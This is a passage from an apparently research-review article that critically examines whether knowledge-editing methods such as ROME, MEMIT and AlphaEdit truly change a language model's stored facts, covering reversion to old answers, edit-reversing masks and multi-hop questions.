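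Zhou and colleagues suggest a more sensitive measurement than the top answer. Let ℓ(a) be the score that the model gives to a as the next word, before it converts scores to probabilities, and let y₊ and y₋ be the right answers to the positive and negated prompts. The difference

D = ℓ(y₋) − ℓ(y₊)

should increase when "not" is added. In Llama-3.1-8B it did so for 97.4% of pairs, even though the final answer was wrong about half the time. The model does respond to negation, but attention heads in later layers promote the word that usually goes with the topic, such as "bird" with "fly". Blocking attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. For the Darrieux edit, "English" takes the place of y₊ and "French" the place of y₋. If "not" raised D as much as it does for known facts, the edit would be responding to negation normally, even if the model still wrote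 "English".

### True or false

In their second test, Liu and colleagues turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply "True" or "False". A habit of writing "English" after "Darrieux" would not help the model answer, because the statement already contains "English".

The table shows how often the edited models answered "True", in percent, again as a range over the methods.

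| Dataset | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 46–77 | 27–37 |
| ZsRE | 60–71 | 46–55 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 46–66 | 13–19 |
| MQuAKE | 16–34 | 12–74 |

Most of these figures are well below the same models' scores for producing the target, and Qwen's are especially low. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen produced the target 93% of the time but accepted it as true only 37% of the time. Llama did better. After AlphaEdit edits on Wiki-Counterfact, it produced the target on 65.4% of the queries and called it true in 65.8% of the cases counted.

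Liu and colleagues selected cases in a way that makes the editors look somewhat worse. They left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, which is sensible because the edit did not cause that answer. But by their description, they kept statements that the model called true before the edit and false afterwards, and counted them as failures. Suppose an unedited model accepts 20 of 100 target statements, and the edited model accepts 60% of those 20 and 60% of the other 80. Leaving out the 12 statements accepted both times gives a score of 48 out of 88, or 55% instead of 60%. The bias grows with the number of statements that the model accepted at the start.

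More seriously, the test includes no questions about the original answer, so a model that had simply become inclined to say "True" would do well. This may explain Qwen's highest score, 74% on MQuAKE with an editor called EMMET. Qwen produced the target on only 38% of those queries, and the other methods scored between 12 and 17% on the true-or-false test. A model that had accepted the correction should affirm the new answer and also reject "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French". Du and colleagues required both responses in their study of prompted corrections.

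These results should be compared with the accuracy of unedited models rather than with 100%. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on only 76.5% of answers without an added "not", even though it had background text to check them against. Llama's results on CounterFact and ZsRE may therefore not be far below its ordinary performance. Qwen's results on CounterFact are harder to explain this way, since guessing would give about 50% and the model rejected most of the answers it would itself produce. But the instruction to be strict may incline Qwen towards "False", and nobody seems to have checked how often, under the same instruction, it rejects facts it knows.

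Where the edited models do well on this test, the results are evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut hypothesis. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama judged 71% of the ZsRE targets true. Unless the model had become more likely to say "True" in general, the edit must affect more than the next word after a name. The model may compare the word in the statement with the word it now associates with the name. If it checks ordinary facts the same way, an edit that supports this comparison would do much of what a stored fact does.

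### A choice between the old and the new answer

In Gu and colleagues' *self-assessment multiple choice* test, the model must answer a question by replying with a letter, A for its original answer or B for the target. A second version adds option C, for uncertainty, which shows whether an edit has left the model undecided. The test took under a minute, whereas grading free answers with another language model would have taken almost eleven hours without parallel processing.

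The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 questions from ZsRE. To make sure the model believed its original answers, the researchers had it write passages supporting each answer, then showed it the passages and asked again. They kept a question only if the answer stayed the same. This is a weak check, because a model can easily repeat an answer it has just read. In their own example, the model was evidently guessing, since it named "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene and supported this with a passage about 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope.

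Gu and colleagues also measured a *likelihood margin*, which shows how strongly the edited model prefers the target to the original answer when it answers the question directly:

margin = log P′(target | question) − log P′(original answer | question)

P′ is the probability under the edited weights. The standard efficacy test on CounterFact records only whether the target is more probable than the original answer, while the margin also measures by how much. Assuming natural logarithms, a margin of 2.95 makes the target about 19 times as probable as the original answer, and a margin of 8.17 makes it about 3,500 times as probable. But the formula as written doesn't adjust for length, so a long original answer raises the margin just because its extra tokens lower its probability. Gu and colleagues also report no margin for the unedited model, so readers can't tell how much the edit changed the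 margin.

| Model | Gives the target in free generation (%) | Margin | Margin on paraphrases | Chooses the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | not reported | not reported | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 14.40 | 10.94 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 8.17 | 6.65 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 2.95 | 0.99 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit does about equally well in free generation and the choice test, while the other two editors do much worse in the choice test. If both columns cover the same questions, the RLEdit model must have generated the target but not chosen it on at least 72.5 − 41.9 = 30.6% of them, and the UltraEdit model on at least 21.2%. Gu and colleagues call these cases surface compliance. RLEdit's large margin also shows that a strong preference in one format may not carry over to another.

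Gu and colleagues write that models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit choose the target less often than the unedited model does, but in this table they choose it slightly more often. The table probably shows the two-option version of the test, while the statement refers to the three-option version, which adds "uncertain". The paper doesn't specify which version the table uses. In a separate check of the prompt's wording, the unedited model chose the target 38 to 41% of the time with two options and 50 to 51% with three, and the 33.7% in the table is closer to the two-option result. In their statement about the two editors, Gu and colleagues also report a surge in "uncertain" answers, which only the three-option version allows. However, a chart from the same experiment counts switches to and from "uncertain", which suggests that the table could show the three-option version too.

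The unedited model chose the target more often when it could also say it was uncertain, which is odd because an extra option should draw choices away from the other two. This change of format moved the result by about 9 to 13 points. In the table, RLEdit and UltraEdit differ from the unedited model by less than that, 8 and 4 points, so the order of these three means little.

It is also unclear which questions the results cover. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues write that results not broken down by type come only from cases where the model failed to generate the target but did choose it. This cannot be literally true of the table, because the model would then have chosen the target every time.

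### Adding evidence to the choice

In practice, a model often answers with a document in front of it. Gu and colleagues therefore repeated the choice test with four kinds of passage in the prompt. For the asteroid question, they were:

- the model's own passage in favor of its original answer, Aubert;
- a passage supporting the target, the astronomer John Russell Hind, who really did discover 14 Irene;
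- an irrelevant passage about a country house in the Scottish Borders;
- a passage crediting a third person, Karl Ludwig Harding, who was not among the options.

The table shows the percentage of target choices.

| Passage in the prompt | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| For the original answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| For the target | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
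| Irrelevant | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| For a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

AlphaEdit showed the largest effect, with one passage supporting the original answer reducing its target choices from 79.4% to 5.9%. Despite this drop, the edited fact behaved much like an ordinary one in this setting. The unedited model changed its answer almost as readily in the other direction, choosing the target 88.5% of the time after reading a passage that supported it. The prompt also told the models to use the given information as well as their own knowledge. The discussion below of why the original answer returns describes the same conflict between a text and an edited fact with much shorter texts.

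Gu and colleagues argue that editing makes models more sensitive to passages favoring either answer, whether or not the edit succeeded. The table supports this only for passages favoring the original answer, which lowered target choices by 20 points in the unedited model and by 23 to 74 points in the edited ones. Passages favoring the target raised target choices by 55 points in the unedited model and by 14 to 52 points in the edited ones. Gu and colleagues base their claim on a chart limited to cases of surface compliance, where the edited models had by definition failed to choose the target, so their target choices had more room to rise.

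Irrelevant text had a surprisingly large effect. Adding a passage about a country house roughly halved how often the unedited, RLEdit and UltraEdit models chose the target answer, but lowered the AlphaEdit model's rate by only 10 points. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that a successful edit protects against distraction. Another possible explanation is that longer prompts make models favor option A, which was the original answer in the prompts they published. They tested the effect of swapping the options, but report results only for the unedited model without a passage.

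When given a passage supporting a third answer, models edited with AlphaEdit chose the target answer 26 points less often, and when "uncertain" was an option, the models chose it much more often. Gu and colleagues call this a "cognitive deadlock". But "uncertain" is a sensible reply if a text says that Harding discovered the asteroid and the only names among the options are Aubert and Hind.

### Damage or an unchanged belief?

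An edited model might also fail the choice test because editing damaged its ability to follow instructions, regardless of what it learned about the fact.

This does happen. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with AlphaEdit. The standard edit success rate stayed at 100%, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 62.8% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. We could not infer anything about such a model's beliefs from its choices. Anand estimated the facts to preserve from a smaller sample than usual (20,000 instead of 100,000), which may have made the damage worse.

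But general damage does not explain Gu and colleagues' results well. When given a passage supporting the target, all three edited models chose it 89 to 94% of the time, about as often as the unedited model, so they could still read the options and reply with the right letter. The ranking of the editors is also evidence against damage. AlphaEdit disturbed unrelated answers the most and lost the most accuracy on general benchmarks as edits accumulated, but it had by far the best result on the choice test. UltraEdit disturbed unrelated answers the least and had the worst result.

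This check covers only part of the objection, though, because reading an answer from a passage is easier than recalling it. A model might follow the format and still have trouble recalling facts in it. The unedited model shows some sign of this. It chose the target on 33.7% of the questions but gave it freely on only 18.1%, so on at least 15.6% of the questions it chose an answer that it had not given freely. Some inconsistency between the formats is therefore normal for these questions, perhaps because many of the original answers were guesses. The corresponding minimums are higher for RLEdit (30.6%) and UltraEdit (21.2%), but editing may not explain all of either figure.

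A better control would give the edited model the same kind of choice about unedited facts, pairing the answer it gives when no options are offered with a plausible wrong one. If it chose its own answer on 95% of these questions but the target answer on only 42% of the edited ones, the format could not explain the difference. Gu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

The experiments with passages need the same control. Anand also edited Qwen with a cautious form of fine-tuning that left its MMLU score unchanged. He gave it questions about unedited facts, each with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after. After editing with MEMIT, which lowered the MMLU score slightly, accuracy was 45.4%. Editing can thus change how a model weighs documents even on subjects that the edits never touched. When an edited model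 stops giving the new answer after being shown a passage, the cause may be this general change rather than a weakness in that edit.

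## Why the original answer comes back

Edited models return to the original answer after passages that argue for it, but also after text that doesn't support it at all. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer for the headquarters of CTV, a Canadian television network, from Toronto to London. If three Wikipedia sentences about the city of Toronto come before the prompt, the model may answer "Toronto" again, even though none of them mentions CTV.

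Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this *superficial editing*. (They are not the Xie team that studied prompted passages.) An edit is superficial if the edited model f′ gives the target answer o* to an ordinary prompt x but the original answer o when a prefix a comes first:

f′(x) = o* and f′(a + x) = o

They used three kinds of prefix, all of which mention the original answer:

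- *Summary*: up to three sentences from Wikipedia about the original answer, like those about Toronto.
- *Repetition*: the original answer many times in a row, such as "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by".
- *Question*: a question that links the original answer to the subject, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

One measure of reversion is the share of these prompts on which the model outputs the original answer. A second measure, usually slightly higher, is the share on which the model gives the original answer a higher probability than the target. The table shows the first measure, in percent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on facts from CounterFact. The efficacy column covers the facts used with summaries.

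| Editor | Efficacy | Reverts after a summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 98.3 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

On Llama, the question prefix causes the fewest reversions for most editors, even though it is the only prefix that connects the original answer with the subject. But on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ROME's edits reverted more often after a question (64.2%) than after a summary (56.0%). AlphaEdit's reversion rate after a summary was higher on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen (72.6%) than on the 7-billion-parameter one (53.6%).

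### How common reversion is

These rates apply only to cases selected because the original answer had come back after an edit. Xie and colleagues first kept only facts that the unedited model answered correctly, since there has to be an original answer to return to. They then edited those facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND separately, kept the cases in which a prefix brought the original answer back, and pooled them into a set of 1,011. AlphaEdit's 72.5% is therefore its failure rate on cases where at least one of those three editors had already failed. Xie and colleagues don't report how many cases they discarded, so nobody can calculate an overall rate from these figures.

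The comparison between editors is more informative. The selection should inflate the reversion rates for ROME, MEMIT and MEND, yet edits made with AlphaEdit revert more often than edits made with any of those three after a summary or repetition.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a benchmark called CHED from 21,782 CounterFact edits, which were not chosen because the model had reverted to the original answer. Before each prompt, they put a short sentence containing a word that the Wikidata database links to the subject, the original answer or the new answer. For an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, one such sentence is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. Almost any preceding sentence lowered MEMIT's success rate a little, but uncommon words linked to the original answer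 lowered it most, from 90.9% with no preceding sentence to 72.7%. Common words linked to the original answer lowered it only to 88.0%. Uncommon words linked to the subject lowered it to 82.2%, and those linked to the new answer to 88.0%. The same sentence lowered the success rate more when it came from the user than when it appeared as the model's own earlier words.

*SUIT* (2025), which proposes another editor, reports results on CHED for prefix sentences that name the original answer. MEMIT's edits succeeded 73.6% of the time and AlphaEdit's 88.6%, compared with 77.8% and 94.2% when the sentence named the target. Naming the original answer instead of the target therefore lowered success by only about four to six points. AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT in these tests but worse in Xie and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests used prefixes of different lengths and chose their cases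 differently, so it is hard to say which ranking would hold in ordinary conversations. For AlphaEdit, at least, reversion after a single sentence seems to affect a minority of edits.

Xie and colleagues also don't report how often an unedited model that normally says CTV is based in Toronto would answer "London" after reading three sentences about London. If it often did, the edited fact would be no weaker than the one it replaced.

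### Which part of the network brings it back

According to Geva and colleagues, information about the subject builds up at the last token of its name during retrieval, and attention heads in later layers then carry the answer to the end of the prompt. A prefix could disturb either step.

To find out which, Xie and colleagues used *activation patching*, which works like the causal tracing described above. They ran an edited model without the prefix but replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from a run with the prefix. Replacing an early-layer state at the last token of the subject made the target answer less probable. Replacing a later-layer state at the last token of the prompt made the original answer more probable than the target.

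They next used the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate vector h into word probabilities as though the model had already reached its last layer:

P = softmax(Uh)

The model normally applies the matrix U to its final hidden state, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With the prefix, the target answer was less probable at the subject's last token, especially around layers 5 to 15 of Llama. The original answer did not replace it, and ranked below the target at that token throughout the early layers. The prefix seems to weaken the new fact at this position without restoring the old one.

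The original answer enters later, at the end of the prompt. There, MLP layers made it less probable, while certain attention layers, such as layer 27, made it much more probable. Xie and colleagues checked that the most important attention heads mattered by setting their output to zero. For ROME on Llama, this reduced the original answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the target's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The original answer was still more probable than the target, so these heads account for only part of the reversion.

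They also looked inside the heads with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

For an input x, component i adds σᵢ(vᵢ · x) times the direction uᵢ, so the singular value σᵢ sets the component's strength. Xie and colleagues selected the 5% of directions whose removal most reduced the original answer's probability in a head's output. In one head, decoding only these directions put the original answer among the five most likely words in 64% of cases, compared with under 5% for the target. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen the directions for promoting the original answer. In a better test, removing the top 10% of directions from the running model lowered the original answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the target's from 16.1% to 22.7%.

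A simpler explanation for much of this is that the heads copy the original answer from the prefix. All three prefixes contain that answer, and a head that copies "Toronto" from the preceding text would produce the same measurements as one that retrieves a stored fact about CTV. Testing this would require a prefix about a third city. If three sentences about Vancouver made the model answer "Vancouver" equally often, stored knowledge would explain little of the effect.

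Two results are less open to this objection. Park and colleagues' sentence about FIBA never mentions basketball, although it might lead even a model with no information about Jordan to answer "basketball". Xie and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to forget certain information, then searched for suffixes that made it answer again. Such suffixes need not contain the answer. Removing the top 10% of directions reduced the original answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%, though this experiment covered only 50 samples.

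### One mask for many edits

To show that the old fact is still in the weights, an experiment has to bring it back without mentioning it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, did this by deleting some of the edited weights. They trained a binary mask K with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ and multiplied the two entry by entry, so that a 1 in the mask keeps a weight and a 0 deletes it.

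For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, and trained a single mask to work on all of them. If the edits had nothing in common, no single mask could reverse them. Training balanced three goals:

- *Restoration.* The original answer should become more probable than the target. The goal is a difference in log probability, R, of at least 3, which makes the original answer about 20 times as probable.
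- *Sparsity.* The share of deleted weights, S, should be at most 10%.
- *Preservation.* The output should stay close to that of the unedited model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

The combined loss is

L = β · KL + max(0, S − 0.1) + max(0, 3 − R)

where β sets the weight of the KL term. The second and third terms disappear once the mask meets their goals.

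The table shows percentages for edits that were not used in training. An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is more probable than the target. The last column shows how often the masked model's most probable next token matches the unedited model's. Before masking, the edited models gave the original answer a higher probability than the target on at most 7% of facts.

| Model | Editor | Weights deleted | Edits reversed | Same top token |
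|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | ROME | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | ROME | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| Llama-3.2 | MEMIT | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | ROME | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 | MEMIT | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

MEMIT changes several layers, but the mask covers only the last of them. On GPT-2 XL, the mask deletes less than 1% of the weights in the edited layers. Only 18% of the weights it deleted after ROME edits were among those that the edit had changed most. Many of the deletions affect a few output dimensions, one of which lost three quarters of its weights.

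Edits also occupy their own parts of the model. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed chosen edits while keeping others in the same model, as long as the model did not contain too many edits.

### The overattention account

Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. Later attention layers then contributed far more to the target answer than they normally do to an original one, while later MLP layers changed little. In Llama-3.2, the increase in the attention layers' contribution came later, at layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removed this increase in both models.

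They conclude that an edit works through *overattention*. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal for "English" at "Darrieux", and later attention layers respond mainly to that signal, so "French" doesn't reach the output even though the network still stores it. This is compatible with the account by Xie and colleagues, in which the later attention layers also determine the outcome. The edited signal dominates those layers when the prompt is ordinary, but when a reminder precedes the prompt, the signal is weaker and the original answer has another route to the output.

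"Overattention" may be too strong a word. Holmov and colleagues measured how much the attention layers added to the answer's score, and a head can add more without attending more if the state it copies from now contains a stronger signal.

They also tested whether editing depends on the weights that the mask deletes. With the mask in place, ROME's success rate on new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to show that the mechanism is necessary. But more than a third of the edits still succeeded, and they report no comparison with a random mask that deletes the same number of weights. Deleting any tenth of the layer that ROME writes to might interfere with editing.

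### Suppressed or erased?

Holmov and colleagues infer that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than erase it. This is partly unsurprising, since anyone who knew the weight change Δ could subtract it and recover the original model exactly. But the mask can undo most edits with one set of deletions, without anyone knowing the change made for each edit.

Because the mask was trained to produce original answers, it might be creating them itself. It has millions of entries, enough to memorize something about its 3,000 training facts. But it also reversed most edits to facts outside its training set, whose answers it can't have memorized. It could still have learned which answers are common for each kind of question, such as "French" for a mother tongue, because the training and test facts came from the same ten relations. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the ROME mask on ten new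 relations without retraining it. It reversed 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama-3.2, down from 79% on Llama with the familiar relations. The drop suggests that some of what the mask learned on Llama was specific to those relations, but most of it was not.

Better evidence that the mask doesn't create the answers comes from applying it to unedited models. If it supplied answers, it should improve their factual accuracy. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested masks trained on five editing methods and found that they mostly lowered accuracy. It fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3% on GPT-2 XL, and from 33.0% to between 26.5% and 28.9% on GPT-J. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 52.8% without a mask and between 48.9% and 53.7% with one.

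The mask's training still used original answers. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used neither training nor answers. They reasoned that an edit strong enough to override a fact should show up among the largest singular components of the edited matrix. They therefore dropped the k largest and kept the rest:

W(reversed) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, for i > k

With ROME, this restored the unedited model's next token for 94% of edits on GPT-2 XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% on Qwen2.5-7B. These are the best results over a range of k, so they slightly overstate the method's success. But the formula doesn't refer to any fact, so the restored answers must come from the remaining weights.

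AlphaEdit's changes are less concentrated. In GPT-2 XL, removing 475 components from each edited matrix restored 81% of next tokens. In Llama-3-8B, removing 2,162 components, more than half of those in each edited matrix, restored 64%. If the model still produces its original next token after losing that much, it presumably relies largely on other parts of the network to produce it.

### How much of the old fact returns

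Comparing only the next token can misjudge whether a reversal restored the original fact. The unedited GPT-2 XL continues "David Beckham is a professional" with "soccer player", and after reversal it writes "footballer", which expresses the same fact but begins with a different token. Conversely, Llama-3-8B originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets" and after reversal wrote "for the New York Jets", so the next token matches although the team is different. Many prompts also don't elicit the edited fact at all. Qwen continues "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with an age both before the edit and after the reversal, although the edit concerned a place.

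Holmov and colleagues' main measure has a related weakness in that it counts an edit as reversed as soon as the target becomes less probable than the original answer, even if both are improbable. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5%, compared with 87% for the targets after ROME edits, so for many of these facts there was little knowledge to recover. Unedited GPT-J prefers the original answer on about 83% of CounterFact prompts. If GPT-2 XL is similar, a reversal rate of 82% may be close to a complete return to its earlier preferences.

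Baser and colleagues recovered original answers without changing the edited weights. They trained a prefix of 16 artificial input vectors on 1,000 edited facts and placed it before the prompt. The prefix restored the unedited model's top token for about 80% of other edited facts, averaged over three models and five editing methods. A version made of ordinary text tokens restored it for 49%.

Unlike the mask, the artificial prefix also changes what unedited models say. It raised factual accuracy on unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 52.8% to between 62.9 and 77.3%. Baser and colleagues suggest that it helps a model retrieve facts it already stores. It may also just make the model answer directly, because the share of replies that began with the expected answer rose even more, from 29.1% to as much as 71.8%. The prefix therefore changed the opening of over 40% of the unedited model's replies,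 which is hard to reconcile with the same prefix reportedly restoring that model's usual top token 84% of the time after MEMIT edits. The two tests may have used different facts, but either way, the 80% probably doesn't measure the removal of suppression alone.

Their measurements inside the network help to explain how text in front of a prompt can weaken an edit. For the subject's key vector k, the edited layer produces

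(W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk

The edit contributes only Δk. Text before the name changes k, and the further k moves from the key that the editor used, the smaller Δk is likely to become. Baser and colleagues found that their prefix reduced the size of Δk, summed over the edited layers, by 82% on GPT-2 XL, 87% on GPT-J and 64% on Llama-3. A summary about Toronto may have a similar effect, which would fit the weaker build-up of the new fact that Xie and colleagues observed. However, a smaller Δk is not enough to bring back the original answer, since Δk shrank about as much for facts that the prefix failed to restore.

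Editing methods can account for such text when computing an edit. ROME and MEMIT use random snippets that have little to do with the fact. Park and colleagues' editor, CoRE, instead uses snippets that contain the subject, the original answer and the target, and penalizes differences between the hidden states these snippets produce. This considerably reduced the damage from preceding sentences.

### Scope of the evidence

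Most of the evidence for suppression concerns editors that write directly to MLP layers. Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT, on models of up to seven billion parameters, and examined the internals of only the two smaller ones. Baser and colleagues extended the mask to AlphaEdit and three other editors related to MEMIT, on models of up to eight billion parameters. The mask restored the top token for 71 to 83% of edits on the GPT models and 62 to 78% on Llama-3. Youssef and colleagues reversed over 70% of MEND's edits on the two GPT models by dropping a single component. These studies did not test models trained on synthetic documents, where the correction involves many more weight changes.

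Baser and colleagues acknowledge that bringing back an old response does not show that the old knowledge is intact. It also does not show that the model still believes the old fact. Researchers could compare edited facts with facts that changed within the training data, such as who leads a country. They could train a mask to make an unedited model name former leaders of some countries, then test it on other countries. If the mask brought back former leaders as easily as the existing masks bring back original answers, a recoverable old answer would be a normal result of learning that a fact has changed.

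## Related facts, combined facts and repeated edits

A model that has taken on a new fact should also change its answers to some questions that don't ask for that fact. If a company has a new chief executive, for example, the question of who employs that person has a new answer too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these further changes *ripple effects*. They defined them as all the facts that a model has to add, change or delete to match the world after an edit. (Other researchers use the term differently. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), it mostly means unwanted changes to distant facts.)

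Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. The table shows the expected result of each test after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Expected after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
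| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The preservation and relation specificity tests check for damage, and the other four check whether the edit has spread. Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the edited fact but often not its consequences. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, models did worst on the two compositionality tests. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Simply putting the edit in the prompt worked better than all the methods that changed weights, though it was far from perfect.

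### A question in two steps

*MQuAKE* (2023) builds its benchmark from *multi-hop questions*, which a model can answer only by chaining several facts. In its example, an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British Prime Minister, and the question is who is married to the British Prime Minister. The model has to identify Sunak as the Prime Minister, then recall that his wife is Akshata Murty. Sunak is the *bridge* between the two steps. The edit never mentions Murty, so the model cannot answer by repeating words from the edit. If it answers "Carrie Johnson", it is still using Boris Johnson as the Prime Minister, even if it says "Rishi Sunak" when asked directly who holds the office.

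The question "Who is the Prime Minister of the country where Shakespeare was born?" also needs two steps, but the edited fact comes last, so the answer is "Rishi Sunak" itself. A model that had only become more likely to write that name might get it right.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, scored *bridge questions*, like the one about Murty, separately from *endpoint questions*, like the one about Shakespeare. Of the 300 two-step MQuAKE cases that Shi used with Qwen2.5-7B, 241 were endpoint questions, so an overall MQuAKE score is a poor measure of whether a model can reason from a new fact.

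Shi tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. The unedited models, using their original facts, answered 51 to 54% of the bridge questions correctly. After fine-tuning on the new facts, the models answered about 30% correctly. With AlphaEdit they answered 46 to 53% correctly, close to the unedited models. Fine-tuning did better on endpoint questions, scoring 81 to 89%, while AlphaEdit scored 2 to 12% when the model had to work out the edited subject for itself.

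AlphaEdit fails because its edits, like those of other locate-then-edit methods, take effect only where the model reads the subject's name, here "United Kingdom", and the question about Shakespeare doesn't contain that name. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on the name in this way, but its high score may come partly from giving the new answer too often. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 kept only 42% of its correct answers about other subjects with the same relation. A model that named Sunak as the Prime Minister of most countries would do well on endpoint questions.

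The unedited models' chains contained only ordinary facts, so ordinary facts work in both positions at least some of the time. By comparison, an AlphaEdit edit works much like an ordinary fact when the question names its subject, but hardly works at all when it doesn't.

### Why a model can state a fact but not use it

Two-step questions are hard for unedited models too. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that a model starts on the second step only in its later layers, which may no longer contain the fact it needs. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers.

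Shi investigated what goes wrong after fine-tuning in particular. The model takes the second step from the hidden state it produces for the phrase "the British Prime Minister". Shi compared this state with the unedited model's hidden state for the new name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Rishi Sunak". In layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28, where the second step stops drawing on the bridge, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one on 23% of questions before the edit and on only 38% after fine-tuning.

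Shi then replaced that hidden state with the unedited model's state for the new entity and changed nothing else. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the bridge questions, this raised Qwen2.5's scores from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the fine-tuned model can take the second step, but it usually starts from the wrong person. This is unusually direct evidence of surface compliance, because the model outputs the new answer while a hidden state used in its reasoning still resembles the old one. But 25 to 56% of the models' errors don't fit this pattern, because the models repeated the bridge, for example by answering "Rishi Sunak" when asked for the Prime Minister's spouse.

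Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L(text) + w · (L(read) + L(keep))

L(text) trains the model to write the new fact. The second term is

L(read) = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the edited model's hidden state at the end of a description such as "the head of government of the United Kingdom", and e is the unedited model's state on reading the new name. L(keep) is the same kind of distance for other subjects, such as other countries, and penalizes any movement from where they were. The weight w is 3.

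With LEGIBLE, the models answered 62 to 71% of bridge questions correctly, more than they did with their original facts. CaKE, an editor that trains on practice questions written by another language model, scored 27 to 34%, no better than plain fine-tuning. More examples of reasoning apparently don't help if the model still represents the wrong entity at the bridge.

The scoring leniently accepted the right name anywhere in a ten-token reply to either of two wordings. Under a stricter rule that also rejected replies containing the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE fell to 45–53% and the unedited models to 30–37%, so the order stayed the same. More seriously, models trained with LEGIBLE kept only 46–66% of their correct answers about neighboring subjects. These models use the new fact more readily than an ordinary one, but they also apply it where it doesn't belong.

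All of this concerns immediate answers. A fine-tuned model would presumably do much better if it first wrote "The Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak", because the name would then be in its context for the second step.

### Other recent results

Some systems work through the reasoning steps explicitly, without changing the model's weights. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, by Guo, Sun and colleagues, describes one that splits a question into smaller ones and searches a store of edits for each. A separate classifier decides whether the retrieved edit should replace the model's own answer.

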